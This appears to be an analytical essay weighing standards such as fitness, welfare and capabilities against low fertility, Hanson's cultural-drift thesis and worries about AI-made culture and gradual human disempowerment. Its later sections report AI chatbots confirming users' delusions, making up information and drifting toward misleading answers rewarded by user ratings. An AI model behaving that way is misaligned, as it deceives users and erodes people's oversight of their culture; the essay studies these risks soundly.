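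Romania provides better evidence about causes, because a change in the law suddenly raised births. In 1966 the government banned abortion and contraception, and the fertility rate rose from 1.87 to 3.59 in a year, then fell below 3 by 1970. UNFPA reports that when the policy ended in 1989, Romania had the highest maternal death rate in Europe, and that unsafe abortions caused about 87 percent of those deaths. Parents had abandoned vast numbers of children, and children born under the ban did worse at school and at work. After the ban ended, maternal deaths fell sharply and the fertility rate dropped to 1.84 in 1990.

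Most of this harm came from taking away people's control over births, so it isn't evidence that a couple who want and have four children are worse off than a couple who want and have two. Having fewer pregnancies does directly reduce a woman's risk of dying in childbirth. If each birth had a 1 in 200 chance of killing the mother, a woman who gave birth six times would face a risk of about 3 percent, compared with about 1 percent for a woman who gave birth twice. This benefit is tiny where very few mothers die in childbirth.

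Governments can also make families smaller by restricting people's freedom. When China limited family size, some parents left their extra children off the household register to avoid fines, and those children could lose access to medical insurance and basic schooling.

The evidence on schooling and work is harder to interpret. In the Swedish study, children from small families got better marks even after the researchers allowed for social class, but parents who cared more about schooling may also have chosen to have fewer children. UNFPA's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026) credits falling teenage birth rates with helping more girls finish school. That is plausible, but a girl who expects to finish school also has more reason to postpone having a baby. The same problem arises with women's jobs, since having fewer children leaves more time for paid work, but having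 a job is also a reason to keep a family small.

A capability standard counts the opportunity to have children as well as the opportunity to avoid having them. A woman who has one child because she can't afford a second has lost something that a woman who wanted only one has not.

### Are parents happier?

UNFPA's *Demographic Futures Survey* (2026) covered 108,926 adults aged 18 to 39 with internet access in 73 countries. Eight in ten rated the joy and happiness that children bring as an important reason for having them. Most respondents were already parents, so many were speaking from experience. But a father who delights in his children may also be exhausted and short of money, so asking people why they have children can't show whether they are happier overall.

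Comparing parents with childless people doesn't answer the question either, because it partly compares couples with single people. Almost 80 percent of those surveyed called having a partner an important precondition for parenthood. Following the same people from before a first birth until years afterwards is a better test, but the effect of a first child may differ from the effect of a third, which matters most for judging small families.

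The answer may also depend on the measure. A mother who is up all night with a baby could report more tiredness and worry while rating her life as a whole more highly. The benefits and burdens of having children come at different ages, and someone overwhelmed by three small children at 35 may be very glad to have them at 75.

### Wanted and actual families

UNFPA's 2025 report includes an online survey of more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries, which together have over a third of the world's population. In every country, the most common ideal number of children was two. People of reproductive age were asked how many children they expected to have, and people aged 50 and over were asked how many they had had.

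| Compared with their ideal | Reproductive age (expected) | 50 and over (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer children | 11% | 31% |
| The ideal number | 37% | 38% |
| More children | 7% | 12% |
| Did not know or would not say | 45% | 19% |

Among older people, having too few children was more than twice as common as having too many. Younger people may be doing better, or they may be too optimistic about how many children they will have.

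Some people expect to have more children than they want and others expect fewer, sometimes in the same country. In South Africa, 17 percent expected more and 17 percent expected fewer. In Nigeria, where women have about five children on average, more than one in ten expected more than they wanted, according to UNFPA's *The fertility fallacy* (2025). Across all 14 countries, about a third of people said that they or their partner had experienced an unintended pregnancy. Almost a quarter had wanted a child at a time when they felt unable to have one, and over 40 percent of those people did not end up having that child. About 13 percent had experienced both an unintended pregnancy and a time when they felt unable to have a child they wanted.

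Money was the most common reason people gave for having fewer children than they wanted. It came up in 39 percent of answers, ranging from 58 percent in South Korea to 19 percent in Sweden. Yet Swedes also have too few children to replace themselves, so removing money worries might not much change how many children people have. When people say they can't afford another child, some mean that they couldn't feed one, and others mean that they would have to give up something they value more.

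The usual doubts about preferences also apply to these answers. Parents may be reluctant to tell a survey that they had one child too many, and couples who had only one may have come to think of one as ideal. The two kinds of disappointment also aren't equally serious. *The “real fertility crisis”?*, written for Population Connection, a group that campaigns on population growth, complains that news coverage of the UNFPA report focused on people with too few children and neglected the worse problem of women who lack control over their own bodies. The complaint has merit, because a woman whose husband forces her into a fifth pregnancy has suffered a graver wrong than a couple who waited too long to have a second child.

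Giving everyone the family they wanted would probably not stop populations from shrinking. If each of the older people who had too few or too many children had missed the number they wanted by one, giving them all that number would have added 31 children and removed 12 for every 100 people. That would raise a fertility rate of 1.4 to only about 1.6. Even if everyone with too few children had wanted two more, the rate would reach only 1.9.

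### From one generation to the next

A country with a fertility rate of 1.4 has about two-thirds as many children as it needs to replace the parents' generation, since 1.4 divided by 2.1 is about 0.67. At that rate, and leaving migration aside, each new generation will be about a fifth of the original size after four generations, or roughly 120 years. A country with a million births a year now would then have about 200,000.

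A group can shrink this much and still survive. A language with 50 million speakers would have about 10 million left, which is plenty for schools, newspapers and novels. One with 50,000 speakers would have 10,000 and could be in serious trouble. Immigrants can also maintain a country's population, and its culture if they adopt it, but this will be harder as more countries shrink. Two-thirds of the world's people already live in places where the fertility rate is below 2.1.

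### Hanson's case that culture is drifting

The American economist Robin Hanson thinks low fertility is the clearest symptom of a wider failure. In *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that cultural evolution used to keep human societies on course and no longer does. His argument is about norms that people can hardly change alone, such as when to marry or what earns respect. He accepts that technology and business methods, which a single firm can change, are still improving at record speed.

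Hanson compares a society to a car, which stays on the road only if its driver can see and steer well enough for its speed. Societies stay on course through variety, which ensures that some groups have better norms than others, and selection, which lets those groups replace the rest. Variety and selection have to be strong enough to keep up with changes in people's surroundings and with drift, meaning changes in norms that have little to do with survival. Three hundred years ago, Hanson argues, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures faced war, famine and disease in surroundings that changed slowly. Since then:

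- nation states, and later a worldwide elite, have absorbed most of those cultures,
- health, wealth and peace have become so common that cultures hardly ever die,
- the world economy has come to double in less than 20 years,
- people have made heroes of activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

He concludes that norms have probably been drifting into maladaptation for more than a century. Some may have changed at random, while others may have moved back towards the habits of foragers, with more leisure, less religion and fewer children. If current trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, would come to dominate within a few centuries.

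### Have variety and selection really weakened?

Elites in different countries have become more alike, but this may not last. Commenters on Overcoming Bias pointed out that Catholic Europe was fairly uniform until printing and Protestantism broke it up, and that the internet now lets people form new groups without living near one another. Another commenter replied that members of online groups still live under the same laws as their neighbours, which limits how different their lives can be. This objection is stronger for marriage law or schooling than for family size, which most governments leave to couples.

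The claim about selection is weaker. Hanson writes that neighbours quickly replaced a peasant culture that developed bad norms. But on the New Guinea estimate, selection between groups takes many centuries to spread a helpful custom. If it was always that slow, it can't have corrected bad norms quickly. Cultures can also change without dying, because people drop customs that work badly and copy ones that work better. One of Hanson's readers gave the example of slavery, which people in many places abandoned without the slaveholding population dying out.

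In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that an error societies once corrected in about 50 years would now take about 275 years to correct. He got the figure by asking five AI chatbots for estimates and taking the middle one, so it is a guess.

Low fertility may also have causes other than drift. In the same post, Hanson describes a rival explanation, that old habits such as seeking status no longer work as they once did. Random drift alone should raise fertility in some countries and lower it in others, yet fertility has fallen almost everywhere. A shared global culture could have drifted in one direction, as Hanson believes, but expensive schooling and better contraception would also cause a widespread fall, without any breakdown in cultural evolution.

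Hanson's other possible examples of maladaptation, such as drug addiction and too much regulation, need separate evidence. A regulation can waste a lot of money without affecting how many descendants people have.

### Why care about fitness?

Hanson's answer to people who don't care how many descendants they leave is that "maladaptive lineages go away." Anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants over the long run needs those descendants to exist.

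This is a good argument for some people, but it treats survival as a condition for achieving other things, not as a measure of how well a culture serves anyone. It also justifies having only enough children to keep a lineage going, which is far fewer than would maximize fitness. People can also pass on what they value without having children, as celibate monks have done for centuries by recruiting other people's children, though this works only while others keep having them.

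*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a further objection. If the Amish replace modern liberal societies, selection between cultures is working exactly as Hanson says it should. The things he fears losing, such as innovation and liberal values, matter to people in the culture that would disappear. They can reasonably want their values to last, so the objection doesn't show that his fears are mistaken. But it does show that his argument rests on more than fitness, since someone who values freedom would gain little from having descendants who survived by giving it up.

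### Could the Amish take over?

Hanson says that the Amish and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, have been doubling every 20 years. He compares them to the Christians who took over the Roman Empire by growing at the same rate for three centuries.

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish people live in North America. It gives a doubling time of about 20 years, but its own figures imply slower growth. The population rose by 32 percent between 2017 and 2026, a rate at which it would double in about 22 years. In the latest year it rose by 10,245, or 2.5 percent, and at that rate doubling would take about 28 years. Growth was about the same the year before, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile, 2025* (2025), but it was 3.4 percent in 2022, based on figures in MAP Ministry's *Amish Community Bucks National Population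 Trends*. These are estimates, so it is too early to be sure of a lasting slowdown.

The doubling time matters a lot at first. A reader of Overcoming Bias calculated that if fewer than 3 million Amish and Haredim doubled every 20 years, they would number about 100 million in a century, or 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's people. Doubling every 28 years would give about 36 million. But after 300 years even the slower rate would produce 5 billion, so slower growth would only delay a takeover. It matters more whether the groups keep their birth rates and their members.

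Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, set out the condition. Let *F* be the number of surviving daughters per woman in a high-fertility group, and *p* the share of daughters who keep their mothers' habits. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only when

*p* × *F* > 1.

Amish families have five or more children on average, so *F* is about 2.5, and at least 85 percent of children join the church. Multiplying these gives about 2.1, so the group roughly doubles each generation. At this level of retention, the Amish would keep growing until their families fell to about 2.4 children. With families of five, they could lose up to 60 percent of their children without shrinking.

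Most high-fertility groups have a much smaller margin against population decline. Arenberg and colleagues give an example in which women in a high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters, and 80 percent of those daughters stay in it. Women outside the group have 0.33 daughters, and a quarter of those daughters join it. The population still shrinks by about 1 percent each generation, even though daughters tend to take after their mothers.

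The same paper reports that fertility fell in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups of women in India, divided by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in towns. In the United States, religious women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children than those born in the 1940s, roughly the same fall as among other women. This is strong evidence that religion in general won't keep families large, but weaker evidence about the Amish, who are far more separate from their neighbours than most religious Americans. According to Overcoming Bias' *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, Boyd and Richerson thought that Amish and Hutterite customs block the competition for professional status that spreads small families elsewhere.

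Other researchers are more confident that fertility will recover. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) expect large families to become more common again because family size is partly heritable. According to Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, their model puts world fertility in 2100 at 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82. Galiani and Sosa's *Composition Beats Collapse* also predicts continued growth, driven by religious communities with large families, using a model of how parents pass on religion. But the strength of inheritance can change. In *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, Vogl used data from 40 developing countries and found that the link between mothers' and daughters' family sizes broke down as fertility began to fall, then strengthened later.

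*Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023) suggests that genes that make people want children could spread now that people can have sex without having children. This would happen within every group, so it wouldn't depend on groups like the Amish becoming the majority, but it might take many generations.

A minority also lives under conditions a majority wouldn't have. The Amish don't have to run an army, a power grid or a vaccine industry, because other Americans do. If they became half the population, some of them would have to do this work or everyone would have to go without it, and either could change how they live. Their growing numbers already make land a concern, and Elizabethtown College lists reasonably priced farmland and non-farm jobs among the reasons families start new settlements.

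A culture could also succeed by the standard of fitness in ways that limit its members' capabilities. Jabberwocking's *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* attributes the success of such groups to keeping women at home and poorly educated. This is too simple for the Amish, since boys also leave school after the eighth grade, but what a woman can do afterwards is still limited.

Hanson's confidence in his projection seems to vary. In reply to readers, he called it naive and denied that it was "very likely", though he thought it more likely than any other specific scenario. In Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Rationality*, he writes that he now expects the descendants of such groups to "win" within a few centuries. He also doubts that their victory would solve the problem that worries him, because their own norms would start to drift once they were rich and peaceful.

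### The case against depopulation

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso also worry about a shrinking world population, but their concern is its effect on welfare. Morris quotes the three main claims of their 2025 book, *After the Spike*, in a review with the same title. They think that people will most likely keep having too few children to replace themselves, that a stable population would be better than a shrinking one, and that nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

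Spears and Geruso mainly argue that people benefit from one another's existence. Penguin's summary of *After the Spike* says that having fewer people makes it harder to escape poverty and disease. Suppose a vaccine costs $10 billion to develop. That is $1 per person in a world of 10 billion people and $10 per person in a world of 1 billion, and the larger world also has more people who might invent it. *With a Whimper*, an earlier chapter by Spears and Geruso (2023), adds that a disaster a large population could survive might wipe out a small one. Anyone who judges by total welfare has a further reason to agree with them, because a larger population would mean more people with lives worth living.

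According to Publishers Weekly's *After the Spike*, Spears and Geruso think depopulation would harm the environment. Timing is a clear reason not to rely on smaller families to stop climate change, since the population will probably keep growing for decades while emissions need to fall now. Over several centuries, though, a smaller population could leave much more room for forests and wildlife.

In a critical review, *If something can't go on forever, it will stop*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2025) expects the world's population to halve every century after 2100 and reach a billion around 2400. He argues that a billion people are enough for a modern economy, because the rich countries of the OECD had fewer than that until 1980 and made nearly everything they needed. A billion people could still fill dozens of large cities. He cites an estimate that civilisation might need 100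 million people, a level he thinks the world won't fall to for almost a thousand years.

Quiggin's timetable depends on fertility staying well above 1.4. At a fertility rate of 1.4, with generations 30 years apart, a world population of 10 billion in 2100 would fall to about 170 million by 2400 and below 100 million about 40 years later. His example of the OECD shows that a billion people can run a modern economy, but not that they would cure diseases as quickly as 10 billion could. But a billion well-educated people might discover more than several billion who never had the chance to finish school, and Quiggin thinks we should feed and educate all the children we have before worrying about having too few.

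Other critics question the goal of replacement-level fertility. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, describes a commentary by Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz, who argue that persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, reports that the economist Adair Turner has made a similar case. Whether they are right probably depends on how low fertility falls. A slow decline gives a country time to adjust pensions and schools, but at 1.4 children per woman, each generation has to support an older one that started out 1.5 times its size.

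Both sides agree that governments don't know how to raise birth rates much. Spears and Geruso hope that easing the burdens on parents will help, but Quiggin points out that policies that make raising a family easier often make other ways of living easier too. Geruso and Spears themselves report in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that such policies can have large effects on births in a given year without much changing how many children women have over their lifetimes. Quiggin expects people to take drastic action if civilisation is ever in danger. Romania's experience is a reason to look for better methods long before then, because women would suffer most if a frightened government used force.

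The table compares small families with families large enough to replace the population. The verdicts about later centuries assume that fertility stays low.

| Standard | People alive today | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic fitness | Worse in modern Sweden, where people with fewer children had fewer descendants | Probably worse, unless a future crisis favours small, wealthy family lines |
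| Subjective well-being | Unclear, and likely to depend on whether people have the family they wanted | Unclear, with more spent on each child but slower innovation and more old people to support |
| Capabilities | Better where people gained control over births, but worse for those who can't afford the children they want | Good if smaller generations are better educated, but at risk if the economy shrinks too far |
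| Reflective endorsement | Mixed, with people over 50 more often having too few children than too many | Unknown, because later generations may want different families |
| Survival of the group | Little immediate danger for large groups, more for small ones | Worse, unless enough newcomers join or fertility recovers |

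## Which standard do worries about AI-made culture use?

Hanson fears that cultural evolution has already stopped correcting bad norms. Kulveit and colleagues think it still limits the worst of them, and fear that AI will remove that limit. They see this as part of "gradual disempowerment", which can happen without any AI seizing power. As AI takes over the work that the economy, the state and culture now need people to do, people lose influence over all three.

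Until recently, only people could invent cultural variants, pass them on and choose between them. AI can now do some of all three. If it comes to do most of this, variants may spread because AI systems process and repeat them easily, regardless of how those variants affect people. In early 2023, for example, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. They posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, could adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as an early case of a cultural variant that lasts partly because machines reproduce it easily.

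### Wants, welfare and survival

Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as satisfying what people want, which is close to endorsement but doesn't require reflection. When discussing culture, they also mention human interests, welfare and flourishing, without defining them. Welfare could simply mean happiness, while flourishing usually means something more like Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

The main safeguard they describe uses yet another standard. They argue that cultural patterns that severely harmed a community usually disappeared when that community lost out to its rivals. At best, this process protects groups' survival. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years without their society collapsing. Competition between groups is also very slow, as the New Guinea estimate suggests.

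Kulveit and colleagues describe a second process that has more to do with welfare. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes often spread because they helped the people who used them. But a variant can also spread by exploiting people's biases, so this process favours whatever appeals to people, whether or not it is good for them.

If AI-made culture no longer depends on human communities, those communities lose some protection against beliefs that would destroy them. It doesn't follow that people will be less happy or less free, because AI can only take away protection that people already have, and competition between groups never reliably made people happy or free.

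Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes what people want, which is a problem for their definition. They point out that many earlier societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. So a culture can satisfy people either by giving them what they want or by changing what they want. A company that sells AI companions could make the companions kinder, or it could persuade customers that human friends are overrated. Both would count as alignment under the definition. Kulveit and colleagues answer that we can still study how culture affects human welfare. That requires a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on what the culture has taught people to want, and they don't choose one.

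### Flourishing with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. Yet these cultures have little influence in the states around them. People in general might likewise make more art than ever while AI produces most of what they read and watch.

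Kulveit and colleagues write that this outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself". But they worry that people, who already fall for addictive content and harmful ideologies, would find these harder to resist if they had less power to steer their culture. In this argument, influence matters as a safeguard. In their discussion of the economy, however, they call the loss of power to direct resources an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards don't fall, which comes closer to valuing influence for its own sake.

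The comparison leaves out how Indigenous peoples lost their influence. Settlers took their land, and governments sent their children to residential schools. Much of the harm came from this violence, so we can't use the comparison to judge how bad a peaceful loss of influence would be. Studies have found lower youth suicide rates in self-governing First Nations communities, which suggests that influence may protect people, but the studies couldn't establish the cause.

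In the more extreme scenario, absolute disempowerment, people no longer benefit from culture at all. They may not understand it, or AI systems may use them as a resource in ideological battles they can't follow. Such a culture would fail by nearly every standard, so the choice of standard matters less.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) illustrates the safeguard with a disaster that Edgerton had used as an example of maladaptation. In 1856 a young woman named Nongqawuse prophesied that if the Xhosa destroyed their herds and grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle. A year later about 40,000 people had starved to death, and survivors had to ask the colonists for help.

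Nobody seems to believe the prophecy today. Kulveit infers that there is a limit to how harmful a culture can be, because a belief that destroys its carriers also destroys itself. He compares such a belief to a virus that kills its hosts too quickly to spread. But a virus that lives mainly in one species can be very deadly to another, because it can survive without the second. Kulveit argues that ideas which spread mainly between AI systems could likewise be arbitrarily bad for people.

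One reader of the essay replied that the Xhosa now number between 9.2 and 9.6 million and are the second-largest ethnic group in South Africa. This reader judges by whether the population survived, and by that standard the Xhosa recovered. Kulveit judges by what happened to the community of 1856, which starved and broke apart. Both can be right. The recovery did not help the people who died in the famine, and a famine that kills 40,000 people is a disaster by any measure of welfare, however many descendants the survivors have.

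The recovery weakens Kulveit's account of how the belief ended. Many believers or their children must have survived, so the prophecy can't have disappeared just because its carriers died. They probably gave it up when the ancestors failed to return. This safeguard doesn't require a community to die, but it does require people to notice a failure. It could work against AI-made beliefs if people could see the damage and work out what caused it. As another reader pointed out, this is much harder when the whole world shares a belief or when believing it does no immediate damage.

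Readers also objected to the comparison with a virus. Most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa carriers, yet they haven't evolved to destroy the Xhosa. Culture that can spread without people might likewise have no particular tendency to harm them. Kulveit describes a more plausible danger, a cultural variant that persuades people to devote their resources to spreading it through AI. Selection would favor more harmful versions of such a variant, since the more it took from people, the further it would spread.

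Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a similar safeguard, in which AI systems depend on people to restart them. Some systems in the model use resources to help people, and others only copy themselves. A failure can hit many systems at once because they share software and hardware. If people mainly restore the helpful systems, helping insures a system against such failures. Helping stops being an advantage if people can't tell which systems helped them or if AI becomes good enough at restoring itself. As long as AI can't restore itself at all, it can't drive the human population to zero, because its own numbers fall when fewer people can restore it.

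Lo and Zhao measure benefit to people by the growth of the human population. This makes their standard unusually clear, but a contented society with 1.4 children per woman would score badly on it.

### "It will probably feel fine"

Kulveit ends by predicting that disempowerment "will probably feel fine" to the people who live through it. He expects them to develop a culture that explains why giving the future to AI is right and a form of moral progress.

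If Kulveit is right, we can't judge whether AI-made culture is good for people by their satisfaction or present approval, since they would say they were content either way. Their endorsement would be circular, as it is when people judge their upbringing by values they learned from parents and teachers, except that here the values would come from AI. Voting wouldn't help either, since Kulveit thinks the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle.

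The same forecast would have been true of some good changes. A slaveholder in 1750 might have predicted that his descendants would free their slaves and develop a culture that called this moral progress. He would have been wrong to take this as a warning, even though he was right about how they would feel. So Kulveit needs another standard to show that a future in which people feel fine is bad.

He doesn't name one, but when a reader asked for concrete examples, he gave several that fail by different standards:

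- People decide that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and give them their resources. This fails by human influence, and perhaps by survival.
- People plug themselves into machines that keep them blissful, and stop caring about the world outside. This fails by any objective list that includes knowledge or friendship, but does extremely well by how people feel.
- AI-made culture slowly restricts people's freedom in order to protect them from harm. This fails by capabilities, though people might live longer.
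- People upload their minds to computers. This fails by genetic fitness if they stop having children. Whether it fails by welfare depends on whether the copies are conscious and live well.

Someone who judges a culture only by happiness should welcome the bliss machines. A standard based on what people endorse on reflection could still count against them, but the people best placed to warn against such machines may be those alive now, whose values also come from a culture.

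### Measuring human influence

Subramanyam Sahoo proposes a standard that doesn't depend on how people feel. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting, but a change in what they value may not feel like a loss. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, therefore wants governments to track a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four scores from 0 to 1:

- *production*, the human-made share of the culture people spend their attention on,
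- *selection*, the share of decisions about what people see that humans make or meaningfully oversee,
- *participation*, the share of people's social time that they spend with other people instead of AI,
- *diversity*, how varied AI-made culture is compared with human-made culture, up to a maximum of 1.

If AI makes 40 percent of the music people listen to and 20 percent of the news they read, and the two count equally, the production score is 0.7. With scores of 0.3 for selection, 0.9 for participation and 0.8 for diversity, and equal weights, the index is 0.675. Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to set the weights, with guaranteed seats for minority cultures.

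The selection and production scores can differ. In an earlier paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Sahoo describes a future in which people still make plenty of art, but recommendation systems favour whatever attracts attention. Works that express values good for people then disappear from view without anyone banning them. The selection score would be low, but the production score might stay high if people also made most of the popular works.

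A high index doesn't mean that a culture serves its people. A Chinese village in 1800 would get the maximum score for production, selection and participation even if every mother bound her daughter's feet. The diversity score wouldn't apply, because there would be no AI-made culture. The index can also fall when nobody has lost anything. If a widower who talks to other people for an hour a day starts talking to an AI for another hour, his participation score falls from 1 to 0.5, even though he talks to people as much as before.

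Sahoo acknowledges that a community might freely choose AI-made culture and so lower its score, and proposes respecting that choice while keeping the means to reverse it. This makes sense if influence matters because it lets people correct mistakes. But if influence is valuable in itself, the community has lost something even if it never wants to change course.

An invented example shows how much people's influence over their culture can protect them. Suppose that in each generation, human-led culture has a 20 percent chance of developing a terrible custom and a 50 percent chance of getting rid of one it already has. In the long run, it will have a terrible custom about 29 percent of the time. AI-led culture has only a 5 percent chance of developing one in each generation, but people can never get rid of it. AI-led culture is safer at first, but from the seventh generation it is more likely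 to have a terrible custom, and after 20 generations the chance is 64 percent. People's influence would matter much less if AI systems could correct such mistakes themselves.

Someone who values influence for its own sake would prefer human-led culture even if AI-led culture were just as good for everyone and equally easy to correct. Some people would have this preference, much as they might prefer to raise their own children even if a stranger could do it equally well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset its goals. But it also observes that these goals emerge from billions of people, institutions and competing ideas, and that nobody sets them deliberately. Most individuals already have almost no influence over their culture as a whole, so they would mostly lose a small share in a process that nobody directs.

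### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about whether AI is already leading individuals away from their own values. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

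The researchers call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. This standard resembles reflective endorsement applied to one person at a time. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower someone who has GPS. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's deepest values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For instance, an AI model rated a conversation's potential to distort reality as severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusion or made up information.

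Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe potential for distorting actions, where users hand many of their decisions to the AI, appeared in 1 in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. Anthropic says AI's influence on people's personal lives is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

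The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and in 0.018 percent they had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people may never notice the harm or return to complain. But errors could also inflate the reported rates. If the AI model wrongly rated 1 in 5,000 harmless conversations as severe for distorting reality, those mistakes would account for about a quarter of the reported cases.

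Users' ratings support part of Kulveit's forecast. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but the share was well below average when users had acted against their values. Ratings were therefore a poor way to tell whether users had been misled, though they were better for identifying actions users regretted.

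If companies train AI on such ratings, they could select for misleading conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic trained to predict which answers people prefer, and found that choosing answers by its scores didn't much change how common disempowering ones were. In the rated sample, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or their reasons for leaving ratings had changed.

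All of this concerns individuals using one company's chatbot. A culture could change a great deal through millions of small influences, none of which would look harmful in a transcript. The study also uses people's existing values as its standard, so it can't be used to assess a culture that has gradually given everyone new ones.

### When everyone uses the same helper

AI might also make culture less varied. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population in which people learn a skill by copying the best performer they can find. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but results vary and a few do better. The next generation then copies those few.

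In the model, α measures how far learners typically fall short and β how much their results vary. AI reduces both. It reduces them more for people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the work, than for those who use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing the work themselves. If *N* people all copy the same performer, the best of them can expect to surpass that performer by

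β × (ln *N* + 0.58) − α.

Suppose 1,000 people learn a skill for which α is 5 and β is 1 without AI. In Zhong and colleagues' main example, using AI as a complement lowers α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent, while using it as a substitute halves both. The table shows the expected results relative to the performer everyone copied.

| | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −4.4 | +2.5 |
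| AI as a complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| AI as a substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Using AI as a substitute is best for the average learner, so it spreads as people copy whoever is doing well. But it halves how fast the best performance improves. After 18 generations of learning in the simulations, a population that used AI as a complement overtook one that used it as a substitute.

Zhong and colleagues found that using AI as a complement could prevail if people mostly copied how members of their own group used AI. Groups with more varied results then did better, and others imitated them. In one set of simulations, this happened only when more than about 90 percent of such copying was within groups, which seems unlikely on an open internet.

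The model measures a culture by how skilled its members become, not by their welfare or influence. The paper acknowledges that the model has had little empirical testing and that AI might speed up learning. With the numbers in the table, substitute users who went through three rounds of learning would improve by 3.7, compared with 3.1 for complement users who went through one round in the same time. The model also leaves out anything that AI discovers for itself.

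### What the sceptics say

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's economies, states and cultures are "fairly aligned" with what people want. They don't measure this, and a critic can ask how well a culture with so much loneliness or prejudice was serving people before AI. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further and argues that humanity's best interests are "neither well defined nor internally consistent", since people have always helped some groups at the expense of others. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI could make culture worse even if it isn't good now, but they still have to specify who would be worse off and how to measure it.

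Another complaint is that the scenarios are vague about how people would respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People form movements and often push back when they feel that someone is taking away their freedom. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance. They warn, for instance, that a state with the power to protect culture from AI would also gain power over what its citizens think. But they mostly explain why resistance might fail, and don't estimate how strong it would have to be to succeed.

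A reader of Kulveit's essay quoted Tom Davidson's argument that people could constrain AI-made culture as its consumers, because they have strong instincts against dying and he expects them to be rich. Kulveit answers that money doesn't protect anyone from ideas, because culture helps shape what people want to buy. Another reader pointed out that social media already spreads ideas whether or not the people who believe them thrive, and that the results haven't been catastrophic. This reader guessed there was about a 10 percent chance of an existential disaster of this kind if people had AI advisers that did what they intended.

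One sceptic disagreed with Kulveit because the two used different standards. He imagined four people who each own distant stars. Amy gives hers to a digital copy of herself, which changes until its values are alien to her. Bob settles his with happy human societies. Charles does the same but supports a hundred times as many people. Dorothy does better still, supporting many kinds of conscious life in a way that she and her descendants approve of on reflection. Judged by the total number of happy lives, the difference between Bob and Charles is 99 times as important as the difference between Amy and Bob. By that standard, losing control of culture is just one of many ways to waste resources, whereas someone who values human influence would see only Amy's case as a disaster.

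### What would count as harm?

AI-made culture would be harmful by the standard of genetic fitness if it left people with fewer descendants. Researchers could compare people who have AI partners with similar people who don't, but those who choose AI partners may have been less likely to have children anyway. Falling birth rates alone would be poor evidence, since the decline began long before AI could have had any effect.

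Well-being is easier to test. Researchers could pay a random half of a group to give up AI companions for a month and compare how both halves felt, as others have done with Facebook. Doing this with whole schools would be even better, so that no teenager felt left out. If those who kept their companions were happier, that would be evidence of benefit by this standard, even though Kulveit expects that result.

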